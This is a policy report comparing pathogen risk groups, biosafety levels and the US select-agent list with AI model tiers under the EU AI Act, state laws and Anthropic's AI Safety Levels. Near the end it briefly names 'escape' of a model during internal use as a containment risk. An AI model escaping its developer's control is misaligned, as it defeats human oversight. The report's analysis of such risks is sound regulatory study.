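# Pathogen Risk Groups and Select-Agent Lists as a Precedent for AI Model Tiers

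## Background on pathogen classes and AI model tiers

In the United States, the rules for laboratories that keep dangerous microbes rest on three separate classifications. An organism's risk group, numbered 1 to 4, reflects how much harm it can do to people and to the community. A biosafety level (BSL), also numbered 1 to 4, specifies the practices, equipment and building that a laboratory needs for a particular task. Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, and anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register with the government unless an exclusion or exemption applies.

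Since 2023, AI companies and lawmakers have begun to sort AI models into classes, and at least one company took its vocabulary from biosafety. This borrowing has sometimes mixed up the three classifications, although they were developed for different reasons and are used to decide different things.

### Ebola virus under all three

In an appendix to its guidelines for work with engineered genetic material, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) places Ebola viruses in Risk Group 4, the class for agents likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. This classification would be the same even if no laboratory held a sample.

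Laboratories that grow live Ebola virus normally do so at BSL-4, the highest biosafety level. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), which reprints an early text of the American biosafety manual, describes such a laboratory as having sealed openings, airlocks or liquid disinfectant barriers, a room for changing and showering, and a system that decontaminates exhaust air. But biosafety levels are assigned to the work, so they can differ between experiments on the same virus. NIH has invited applications for lower containment when researchers clone a full-length DNA copy of the genome of Ebola or one of its relatives. If an application succeeds, the biosafety level drops for that experiment, but Ebola stays in Risk Group 4.

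The legal listing does not depend on the experiment. A laboratory that keeps a vial of live Ebola virus in a freezer and never opens it still possesses a select agent. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins*, an asterisk marks "Ebolavirus" as a Tier 1 agent, one of a subset with extra security duties. Tier 1 is the top tier, whereas Risk Group 1 and BSL-1 are the bottom classes. Ebola's classifications as Risk Group 4, usually BSL-4, and Tier 1 therefore all indicate the greatest danger.

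Ebola is in the top category of every scheme, but the schemes rank some other agents differently, so a single ranking would not be enough. NIH places *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, in Risk Group 2, yet the species of *Clostridium* that produce botulinum toxin are Tier 1 select agents. HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium, in Risk Group 3, and monkey B virus, in Risk Group 4, are not select agents. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on the select-agent list but has no risk group because NIH's appendix ranks organisms, not toxins.

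Risk groups and biosafety levels match each other more closely than either matches the select-agent list. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, a page for its researchers, says the levels "correlate with but do not equate to" the groups. NIH asks investigators to choose containment by first looking at the agent's risk group and then considering how they will handle the agent.

### How the classifications arose

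Biosafety guidance developed mostly in response to infections among laboratory staff. Surveys of these infections began in the 1940s, according to the National Research Council's reprint. In 1951, the microbiologists Sulkin and Pike reported 1,342 infections from a questionnaire sent to 5,000 laboratories. Only a third had appeared in the scientific literature, and 16% followed a documented accident. By 1976 the total had reached 3,921. In most of these cases, the infected person had simply "worked with the agent", and infectious droplets in the air were a plausible but unconfirmed source.

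Laboratory pathogens mainly endangered laboratory workers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recorded 109 infections in its own laboratories between 1947 and 1973, with no reported spread to families or neighbours. Infections did spread beyond laboratories elsewhere, including three secondary cases of smallpox in two English outbreaks in 1973 and 1978. Still, the profession mainly needed a way to keep technicians from falling ill.

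CDC first classified infectious agents by hazard in a booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, which sorted them into four classes. Laboratories had used the booklet as a general reference since 1969, and its fourth edition appeared in 1974.

The next document, the NIH Guidelines of 1976, is an exception to the general pattern because scientists wrote it for harms that nobody had yet observed. That is closer to the position of people who write rules for AI models. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. They paused some of that work themselves and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss its risks, and NIH turned their recommendations into the guidelines. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed biosafety standards for the research group Arb Research in 2023, reports that the organisers acted partly to keep the matter out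 of Congress's hands, and that NIH gradually relaxed the rules as the research turned out not to be especially risky.

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL) gave laboratories detailed instructions for the whole range of infectious work, which neither document had done. CDC and NIH published the first edition in March 1984. It took the four-class format of the CDC booklet, matched its levels to the four that NIH had already set for recombinant DNA, and described each level as a combination of practices, equipment and facilities. The catalogue entry for the 1984 edition describes the recommendations as a "voluntary guide or code of practice".

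The select-agent list began after Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. According to the SPLC (the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups), prosecutors charged him with receiving stolen property. Congress responded with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which the notes to the U.S. Code date to 24 April 1996. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* recounts that the Act required the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of dangerous agents, and that the rules took effect on 15 April 1997. Because the rules focused on transfers, which is how Harris had obtained his cultures, they largely did not cover a laboratory that already held plague and did not send it elsewhere.

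That gap closed after October 2001, when someone mailed four letters containing anthrax. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that year and the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act on 12 June 2002. The 2002 act extended federal control from transfer to possession and use, and the new regulations took effect on 7 February 2003. A companion law gave the Department of Agriculture its own list of threats to animals and plants. The two departments jointly run the system as the Federal Select Agent Program, and the law requires them to review their lists at least every two years.

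Tier 1 came later. In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to rank the listed agents and consider shortening the list. The resulting rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2012), placed Ebola virus in the top tier. The programme defines Tier 1 by the risk of deliberate misuse, with the potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. This largely explains why *Clostridium botulinum* is in Tier 1 even though a technician can handle it with fairly ordinary precautions. A poisoner could do great harm with its toxin, and laboratory precautions such as gloves and filtered air don't stop someone from ordering a culture by post.

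### Statute, regulation and guidance

The documents in this history also differ in legal force. The 2002 Act is a statute, a law passed by a legislature. In it, Congress told the health department to keep a list of agents that could severely threaten public health, and left most of the detail to the department.

A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under a power granted by statute. The select-agent list is a regulation, so the department can amend it without another vote in Congress, though it must normally publish a proposal and take comments first. For example, the Federal Register (2024) published a proposal that January to change the name of the Ebola entry from Ebola virus to the genus *Ebolavirus*. The final rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), took effect on 16 January 2025. Criminal law also backs regulations of this kind,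 and it is a federal crime, for example, to transfer a select agent to someone the sender knows is unregistered.

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current edition, is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Its editors write in the foreword that it "remains an advisory document" and is not meant as regulation, "although we recognize that some may use it in that way". Guidance can become binding through, for example, a contract, a grant or a regulation that refers to it.

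The NIH Guidelines are the clearest case. Despite their name, they are mandatory for any institution that takes NIH funds for recombinant DNA research. The institution must follow them in all such research, including projects that someone else pays for, or it risks losing its NIH funding. A private company with no NIH money does not face this penalty.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes American oversight as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety that carries enforceable penalties. It calls the select-agent programme a partial exception. An expert Hadshar interviewed thought the exception was feasible partly because the federal government has authority over national security.

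In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its guidelines with a policy on biohazards in general, including unmodified pathogens that cause human disease. According to the NIH (2026) table of changes, compliance would still be a condition of funding. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes moving the risk-group lists into supplementary materials. The existing guidelines remain in effect for now, and comments on the proposal are open until 19 October 2026.

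### AI model tiers

An AI model tier is a class of AI models to which a law, a bill or a company policy attaches its own set of duties. Some tiers start at a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Others start at a capability threshold, which depends on what the model can do in tests, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it indicates danger only indirectly.

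Five schemes matter most for the comparison with biosafety:

- Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 as part of a voluntary company policy, and modelled them on biosafety levels.
- The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out a class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
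- California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large developers of "frontier" models, those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act is a state statute that places safety and reporting duties on large developers of frontier models.
- Illinois' SB 315 is a further state measure directed at the developers of frontier models.

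These schemes do not correspond exactly to the biosafety ones. Anthropic named its levels after biosafety levels, which set precautions, but its scheme also requires an assessment of how dangerous a model is, which in biology is the purpose of risk groups. The AI Act and the state measures are closer to the select-agent rules because they attach legal duties to membership in a class. However, they mostly define the class by its properties, while the select-agent list names each member.

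*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the legal side of the comparison. Anderson-Samways and Acharya chose the select-agent programme because it regulates a field with some of the same difficulties as AI: government has less expertise than the people it regulates, risks are hard to forecast, some arise during research, not only after release, and the science moves quickly. They concluded that the programme had probably done good. By 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered, it had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten. They considered it a reasonable precedent for licensing high-risk AI development, but poor at dealing with pathogens that nobody has engineered yet.

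Their evidence is fairly thin. Ten suspensions show that inspectors found problems and acted on them, but not how many accidents or thefts they prevented. The two authors relied on published literature and interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme, and they acknowledge that some of their lessons for AI are not based on evidence from the programme. Even a record of success with pathogens would not show that the approach would work for AI, because each classification depends on facts about pathogens that may not hold for AI models.

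Risk groups depend on a named organism being much the same in every laboratory, and on doctors having seen what it does to patients. NIH's appendix leaves mutated and recombined strains out of its lists for this or a similar reason. An AI developer can retrain a model within weeks, and a new model has no record of its effects. Biosafety levels require some knowledge of how an agent escapes and which barriers stop it. A listing is of little use unless an inspector can identify the listed item and find whoever holds it. This may be harder with a file that anyone can copy than with a culture in a freezer. To judge whether a part of the biosafety system would work for AI models, we need to identify the conditions it relies on and check whether the models meet them.

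## Sorting pathogens and AI models by danger

A pathogen's risk group depends on how ill the organism makes people, how easily it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. NIH (2019) defines four groups in Appendix B of its guidelines. The World Health Organization (WHO) set out its own four in a 2004 laboratory manual. ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, reprints them beside several national versions in its *Risk Group Database*.

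| Group | NIH | WHO, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No association with disease in healthy adults | Unlikely to cause disease in people or animals. No or low risk to the individual and the community |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious and that medicine can often prevent or treat | Can cause disease but is unlikely to be a serious hazard. Moderate individual risk, low community risk. Effective treatment and prevention exist |
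| 3 | Serious or lethal disease that medicine may be able to prevent or treat | Usually causes serious disease but does not ordinarily pass between individuals. High individual risk, low community risk. Effective treatment and prevention exist |
| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease that medicine usually cannot prevent or treat | Usually causes serious disease and passes readily between individuals. High individual and community risk. Usually no effective treatment or prevention |

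NIH defines its risk groups mainly by how severe the disease is and whether it can be prevented or treated. It mentions community risk only in brackets, as low for group 3 and high for group 4. WHO rated individual and community risk separately for every group and also counted disease in animals.

Neither set of definitions settles every case. The tuberculosis bacterium, in NIH's group 3, spreads from person to person through the air, so it fits WHO's description of that group badly. Monkey B virus, in group 4, often kills the people it infects but very rarely spreads from person to person. Whoever classifies an organism has to weigh several properties, and the definitions contain no rule for how much each one counts.

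### The factors

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, judges a pathogen's severity by its effect on a healthy adult, according to *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026). The classification does not account for pregnancy, existing illness, medication or weak immunity, and employers must assess those risks separately. A pathogen's risk group therefore may not reflect its danger to a particular laboratory worker.

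Transmission covers how easily an organism spreads and by what route. HSE marks some group 3 agents, including HIV, rabies virus and hepatitis B virus, with an asterisk because they do not normally infect people through the air. Laboratories may leave out some group 3 precautions for these agents, particularly those against airborne infection.

The infectious dose is the amount of an organism needed to infect someone. If the dose is low, a small splash or a few inhaled droplets may be enough. NIH's four definitions don't mention infectious dose, but NIH (2024) includes it among the properties investigators should consider when choosing containment, along with the organism's stability in the environment and its route of spread.

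NIH's draft policy of August 2026 explains the basis for risk groups more fully. It divides the factors into pathogen characteristics, such as the fatality rate, infectious dose and rate of transmission, and population impacts. The population impacts include existing immunity, the availability of vaccines and treatments, and the burden on health care. These depend on more than the microbe itself, so its risk group can change even if the microbe does not.

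### Changes in medicine and immunity

In 2023, after updated advice on available vaccines, HSE moved three tick-borne viruses down to group 3: the Far Eastern form of tick-borne encephalitis virus, Kyasanur Forest disease virus and Omsk haemorrhagic fever virus.

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, followed a similar course. NIH provisionally treated it as a group 3 agent from 2020, when little was known about it. According to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), NIH moved it to group 2 on 20 December 2024. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* attributes the change to a review of new information about the virus, immunity in the population, and medical countermeasures. In Britain, the only change in HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021) was the addition of the virus to group 3, and the virus did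 not move to group 2 until March 2026.

HSE puts seasonal human flu strains in group 2, but it puts the strains that caused the 1918 and 1957 pandemics in group 3 because people alive today have little immunity to them. The 1957 virus circulated as seasonal flu for about a decade and then disappeared, which is part of the reason it became more dangerous to the public.

Success against a disease can move its virus into a higher group for the same reason. As the world gets closer to eliminating polio, a laboratory escape could do more damage. An earlier edition of HSE's *Approved List* raised type 2 poliovirus from group 2 to group 3 to meet the expectations of WHO's eradication programme. The 2026 edition did the same for types 1 and 3, except for the weakened strains used in vaccines.

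A new vaccine or treatment does not always move a pathogen to a lower risk group. Regulators have approved a vaccine and antibody treatments for the Zaire species of Ebola virus, but HSE still keeps the virus in group 4. Someone first has to judge that a countermeasure is effective and available enough to justify the change.

### Organisms that appear on no list

NIH's appendix lists only the more commonly encountered agents. If an organism is missing from groups 2, 3 and 4, NIH requires investigators to assess it based on its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed organisms, rather than place it in group 1 by default.

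British law requires anyone who intends to work with an unlisted agent to give it a provisional group, and to choose the higher group if two seem equally suitable. HSE puts any unclassified virus isolated from a human in at least group 2 until evidence shows that it is unlikely to cause disease. South Africa's regulations, as Acts Online publishes them, likewise forbid assuming that an unlisted agent is in group 1.

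These assessments rely heavily on a pathogen's resemblance to known relatives. HSE tells laboratories to treat a new version of a known coronavirus like the virus it resembles, and puts other novel coronaviruses, such as certain bat viruses, in group 3.

This method is harder to apply to an engineered organism that combines genes from several sources and has no obvious parent. NIH suggests starting from the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. Investigators then consider what the sequences do and whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts. The 2026 draft would make assessing the combination a separate step. Under the draft, investigators would also need a containment decision from NIH before starting work on emerging, novel or animal-borne agents for which the American biosafety manual has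 neither a risk group nor a containment level.

These rules put the burden of uncertainty on the person who wants to do the work, so a laboratory cannot handle a new virus casually just because there is no evidence about it.

### Who decides, and where countries disagree

In the United States, NIH maintains the list, but local committees apply it. NIH calls the appendix containing the list a "resource document". According to NIH's record, its advisory committee reviewed the present version in June 1995 and agreed that a risk group is initial guidance for investigators and each institution's biosafety committee. After NIH downgraded SARS-CoV-2, for example, UCLA (2025) told its researchers that the university would set the biosafety level for their work.

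The European Union wrote its classification into law. Directive 2000/54/EC, which protects workers from biological agents, defines four groups in its text and lists the agents in an annex. Member states must put the directive into national law. The European Commission can amend the annex, and its *Commission Directive (EU) 2019/1833* (2019) replaced the whole list. Britain built its system on the same model. The expert Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens prepares the list, the Health and Safety Executive approves it, and workplace safety regulations link each group to a containment level with the same number.

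Because the European list is law, disputes over an agent's risk group can become political. In June 2020, several political groups in a European Parliament committee objected to putting SARS-CoV-2 in group 3 and argued for group 4, to give workers the strongest protection. EUROGIP's *Directive on biological agents* (2020) reports that Parliament and the Commission settled on group 3 with added safeguards. The objectors had a point, since under the directive group 3 agents usually have an effective treatment or preventive measure, and no vaccine yet existed. But a stricter classification would also have had drawbacks. HSA, Ireland's workplace safety authority, notes that even with group 3, the Commission added a footnote to protect COVID-19 testing capacity.

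ABSA's database shows the American, Belgian, Canadian, EU, German, Singaporean and British lists side by side. The lists date from different years, such as 2000 for the EU's and 2024 for Germany's, so some apparent disagreements may only reflect age, though others are real.

Countries have long disagreed about how to classify the tick-borne encephalitis virus. An ABSA table compiled from 1990s lists shows one strain, Absettarov, in group 4 in the United States and Australia and in group 3 in the EU and Belgium. NIH's 2019 appendix still places the virus in group 4, while HSE now places it in group 3. No specific antiviral drug exists, according to the British government's guidance *Tick-borne encephalitis*, so the case for group 3 depends largely on vaccination. Europeans had vaccines for decades before American regulators approved one in 2021, which may explain part of the difference.

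Anthrax is harder to explain. NIH places the bacterium in group 2 and HSE places it in group 3, although both countries have a vaccine and antibiotics. Inhaled anthrax often kills, so it seems a poor fit for a group defined by disease that is "rarely serious". NIH's appendix gives no reasons for individual placements. The most likely explanation is that NIH gave more weight to treatment and to the fact that anthrax hardly ever spreads between people. NIH also places rabies in group 2, while HSE places it in group 3. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms begin, but prompt vaccination can prevent it.

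A pathogen's risk group can change for reasons that aren't medical. In 2024, NIH moved West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus from group 3 to group 2 to be consistent with the containment advice in the American biosafety manual (NIH, 2024). This reversed the intended order, in which investigators start from the risk group and then decide on containment. HSE keeps both viruses in group 3.

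Risk groups can be expected to vary somewhat between countries. WHO's 2020 manual, which ABSA International summarises, ties an agent's group to how likely it is to spread in a particular country, and countries differ in immunity, climate and medical care. Singapore also considers whether an agent could become a weapon, which the United States leaves to its select-agent list. The 2020 manual no longer bases laboratory safety on risk groups, because they had led people to confuse an agent's group with the laboratory level. It recommends assessing the actual work instead.

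### The EU's criteria for AI models

The closest legal counterpart to a risk group is the EU AI Act's class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model can enter this class in two ways.

A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has such capabilities. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception.

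The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

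| Risk-group factor | Nearest criterion in Annex XIII | What the criteria leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability tests, including autonomy and access to tools; kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences | How much harm the capabilities could cause |
| Transmission | Business users in the EU, with high impact presumed at 10,000; registered end users | Use by people who copy a model and never register |
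| Infectious dose | None | How little skill, time or money a user needs to cause harm |
| Treatment or vaccine | None | Whether society can prevent or repair the harm |

Parameters, data and compute have no equivalent in the risk-group factors. They describe how developers built a model, much as genome length describes a microbe, and they matter only as far as they predict what the model can do.

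The gap on severity comes partly from how the Act is drafted. Its definition of systemic risk includes harms to public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, so the Commission has grounds to consider them. But Annex XIII has no separate criterion for the scale of those harms. A model that excels at translation and one that excels at designing toxins could both do well on general capability tests, and officials would have to distinguish between them on their own.

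The lack of a counterpart to treatment has a more practical effect. Suppose a model can find flaws in widely used software, and software makers then use similar models to find and fix them. The original model is now less dangerous, much as SARS-CoV-2 became less dangerous with vaccination. Its provider could request a reassessment, but the Commission would apply the same seven criteria, none of which directly concerns society's defences.

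The Act also measures a model's capability against that of other models. Ebola would stay in group 4 if a deadlier virus appeared, but a model can stop matching the most advanced models because competitors release better ones, even though it is just as able to cause harm. A relative measure would be reasonable if defences improved as fast as the leading models, since older models would then pose less of a threat, but the definition doesn't require anyone to check that defences have kept up.

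The two systems also differ in how they treat organisms and models that have not been classified. A provider must notify the Commission if its model meets the conditions, but a model below the compute threshold in practice stays outside the class unless its provider or the Commission finds that its capabilities warrant inclusion. In biosafety, anyone who wants to work with an unlisted organism must assess it first. A similar rule for AI would require developers to justify a low classification for every new model, which would be burdensome if it applied to small models that plainly resemble safe ones. HSE's approach to new coronaviruses suggests a less burdensome rule, in which a new model takes the class of its closest relative until tests show otherwise. That would work less well for a much larger successor, because its resemblance to earlier models may be a poor guide to its new abilities.

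### Whether a model's hazard is stable

A risk group is useful because it is assigned to the organism rather than to the laboratory. Two laboratories that hold the same strain of Lassa virus both know that it is in group 4, whatever equipment they own.

An AI model's abilities depend much more than a pathogen's on the tools and prompts it is given. A model that only answers questions might give a would-be attacker some advice. The same model could do considerably more with a web browser, the ability to run programs, and software that lets it work through a long task and correct its mistakes. A better prompt can also bring out abilities that an earlier test missed. None of this changes the model file, and anyone with sufficient access can add tools after a regulator has classified the model. Annex XIII takes into account the tools a model has access to, but the resulting class attaches to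 the model, so it may be out of date as soon as another company connects the model to a new tool.

Biologists could fairly reply that a pathogen's hazard isn't fixed either. The danger of influenza depends on who has been exposed to the virus before, and SARS-CoV-2 became less dangerous as people gained immunity and doctors gained treatments. Whether exposure leads to infection also depends on the dose. Even a pathogen's species is an unreliable guide to its danger. HSE lists SARS-CoV-1, which caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and SARS-CoV-2 under the same species, but puts the first in group 3 and the second in group 2. NIH puts ordinary Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, in group 4 and its vaccine strain in group 2.

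The reply is right that a hazard can be classified even if it changes. Biosafety risk groups compare pathogens under fixed conditions: a recognised strain, a healthy adult, and the medicine available at the time. Regulators could likewise rate each AI model with a specified set of tools and a specified amount of effort from a skilled user. NIH assumes that every borrowed gene will function, and a similarly cautious AI rating would assume the best tools that a determined user could realistically attach.

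Those conditions would soon change, however. NIH took more than four years to move SARS-CoV-2 down one risk group, and nobody working at a computer could have changed a whole population's immunity in that time. Software tools can improve within weeks, often in private. New vaccines and treatments usually make a pathogen less dangerous, so an old classification tends to err on the side of caution. An old classification of a model is more likely to understate the danger, because new tools usually make the model more capable.

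Genetic engineering makes sorting pathogens by danger more like sorting AI models, because researchers can alter an organism's properties faster than anyone can observe the results in patients. In its 2026 request for comments, NIH asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for assessment, "particularly when agents are being genetically modified".

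## Choosing a containment level

Once investigators know a pathogen's risk group, they still have to decide what precautions to take. American laboratories do this by choosing a biosafety level for each project.

### What each level adds

Each level includes the precautions of the level below it. The table shows the main additions in the sixth edition of BMBL, the American biosafety manual. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) describes most of them.

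| Level | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Handwashing, no eating or drinking, careful use of needles, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves | Adequate lighting, warning signs on doors |
| BSL-2 | Limited access, an occupational health programme | Biosafety cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol | Self-closing doors, eyewash station |
| BSL-3 | Controlled access, two containers for live material that leaves the laboratory | Cabinet for all infectious work, solid-front gowns or coveralls, respirators where needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inwards, hands-free sink |
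| BSL-4 | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of containment and life support | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, sealed inner shell, separate ventilation, steam steriliser with a door on each side |

The precautions at BSL-1 mostly stop workers from swallowing a microbe or cutting themselves. BSL-2 adds protection against splashes and airborne droplets. Its most important equipment is the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated workbench that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

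BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone inhales them, so staff open containers of live microbes only inside a biosafety cabinet. The building also provides more of the containment than at lower levels. Fans keep the air pressure in the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so air flows in when someone opens a door.

BSL-4 is for exotic agents that often kill, can infect laboratory staff through the air, and have no vaccine or treatment. It also covers related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown. Since one infection could be fatal, the laboratory uses several barriers. Pumped air keeps the pressure inside a worker's suit higher than in the room, so a small tear leaks air outwards, and the room is behind airlocks.

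The *Frequently Asked Questions* page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, distinguishes primary barriers, such as cabinets and sealed centrifuges, which enclose the microbe, from secondary barriers, such as sealed rooms and air-handling systems, which enclose the laboratory. Engineers can test both, and the manual includes yearly performance tests for BSL-3 facilities.

A laboratory can also combine parts of two levels. Most commonly, staff follow some or all BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room, an arrangement many institutions call BSL-2+.

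### The six-step assessment

In its foreword to the sixth edition, CDC describes the manual's core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment" and notes that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. The manual instead gives laboratories a procedure with six steps:

1. Identify the agent's hazards and judge its inherent risk, before any precautions.
2. Identify the hazards of the planned procedures.
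3. Choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions.
4. Review the choice with a biosafety professional, an expert on the subject and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check that staff have the necessary skills and that the safety equipment works.
6. Review the precautions regularly and change them if needed.

The risk group is used in the first step, but it doesn't describe the experiment, the amount of material or the people doing the work. ASPR defines risk as a combination of how likely a harmful exposure is and how bad the consequences would be. A worker's training affects the likelihood, and a vaccine or the worker's health affects the consequences. ASPR warns that no single factor is enough to judge the risk.

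The second step can change the level. *Coccidioides*, the fungus that causes valley fever, grows in laboratory cultures as a mould that produces spores, and inhaling a single spore can cause infection. According to ABSA International, the manual recommends BSL-3 for growing and handling the spores but BSL-2 for patients' specimens.

Hantaviruses, which people usually catch from rodents, span an even wider range of containment levels. Laboratories handle blood and tissue samples in a BSL-2 facility with BSL-3 practices, and grow the virus in cell cultures at BSL-3. For experiments that infect a rodent species in which the virus causes chronic infection, the manual recommends the animal equivalent of BSL-4, because the animals can keep shedding virus into the air and their bedding.

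Precautions outside the laboratory can also lower the level. The sixth edition allows work with the central European form of tick-borne encephalitis virus at BSL-3 if at-risk staff are vaccinated. Most work with West Nile virus needs only BSL-2, but investigators must reassess if they use very high concentrations or a procedure that creates an aerosol.

The fourth step lets someone outside the project object. Stony Brook University tells its researchers that this review is strongly recommended and that a regulator or funder may require it. The fifth and sixth steps matter because a sensible choice of level can still fail in practice. The manual describes a fatal laboratory infection with KIM D27, a strain of the plague bacterium that was weakened because it could not easily take up iron. Investigators found that the researcher who died had a hereditary condition that causes iron to build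 up in the body, which an assessment of the strain alone would have missed.

When data are scarce, the manual favours caution. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023), a forum post whose writer disclaims expertise in biosafety, quotes its advice on "imposing safeguards more rigorous than needed". The writer thought this would be hard to apply to AI because nobody had worked out the equivalent of a better suit or stronger ventilation.

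### HIV as an example

HIV is in risk group 3, so if the biosafety level simply followed the risk group, a hospital would need a BSL-3 laboratory to test a patient's blood. The sixth edition of BMBL recommends different precautions for three kinds of work:

| Work with HIV | Building | Practices and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and other clinical specimens | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
| Growing the virus in research quantities, or handling concentrated virus | BSL-2 | BSL-3 |
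| Industrial-scale volumes or large-scale concentration | BSL-3 | BSL-3 |

Because HIV does not normally spread through the air, the main danger from a blood sample is a needle injury or a splash into the eye, and BSL-2 precautions deal with both. A research culture can contain far more virus than a patient's blood, and some procedures, such as spinning it in a centrifuge, can produce droplets, so staff need stricter practices and better equipment, though not necessarily a different building. With industrial volumes, a leak could expose several people to concentrated virus, which justifies the cost of a different building. In the 1980s, two American workers caught HIV in facilities that produced concentrated virus in bulk, one after being cut by a blunt needle while cleaning equipment.

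Other authorities reason similarly. Canada's *Biosafety Directive for HIV, HTLV, and Related Simian Retroviruses* (2019) allows work with HIV at containment level 2 if laboratories meet additional operating requirements. Vanderbilt University's medical centre requires BSL-3 for material that may contain a risk group 3 agent if the agent spreads by inhalation or if health authorities insist on it. It permits some HIV work at BSL-2+.

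Volume alone does not determine the containment level. Researchers use stripped-down versions of HIV, called lentiviral vectors, to carry genes into cells. The safer designs split the viral genes across four or more pieces of DNA, which makes it very unlikely that a working virus will re-form. NIH advises that level 2 or an enhanced level 2 is often appropriate for these vectors, even for batches of more than 10 litres, although the laboratory must still complete a risk assessment. The same volume of ordinary HIV would require stricter containment.

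### The World Health Organization's 2020 manual

The American manual treats the risk group as a starting point but keeps the four numbered biosafety levels. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, dropped both risk groups and biosafety levels as the basis for its advice, because WHO wanted to stop people from equating the two.

That confusion can lead to too many precautions or too few. A clinic might decide that it cannot test for a group 3 agent without a costly laboratory, even if the test kills the microbe at the start. A laboratory might use only BSL-2 precautions for a group 2 agent, even while producing an aerosol at high concentration. The first mistake matters most in poorer countries, where money spent on a sophisticated ventilation system may leave less for training and maintenance.

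Under WHO's procedure, laboratory staff gather information, evaluate the risks, plan how to control them, put the control measures in place, and review the results. All laboratories follow core requirements, such as good technique, training and safe disposal of waste. If the assessment finds a greater risk, they add "heightened control measures" chosen for that risk. Only a small amount of work needs maximum containment, which resembles BSL-4.

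The main drawback of matching precautions to the work is that different laboratories may assess the same work differently. A rule that assigns every group 3 pathogen to level 3 is crude, but everyone who applies it gets the same answer. WHO recommends standard methods so that assessments are repeatable and comparable in the same context, and notes that many organisations offer templates and checklists. Two committees using the same template will consider the same questions but may still weigh the answers differently, so some inconsistency is unavoidable.

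### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic set out its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond that of a search engine. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

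The company took three things from biosafety: numbered levels, precautions that become stricter as the danger grows, and the idea of containment. It distinguished the risks of deploying a model from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one, such as theft or escape during internal use.

It also promised to pause training if it could not yet meet the safeguards for the next level. This was perhaps the closest parallel with biosafety practice. A laboratory without a BSL-4 facility sends work that requires growing Ebola virus elsewhere, or waits, rather than doing it at a lower containment level.

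However, the 2023 policy used the label "ASL-3" both for a model with certain abilities and for the measures for handling it, as if Risk Group 3 and BSL-3 were the same classification. WHO had tried to clear up a similar confusion three years earlier.

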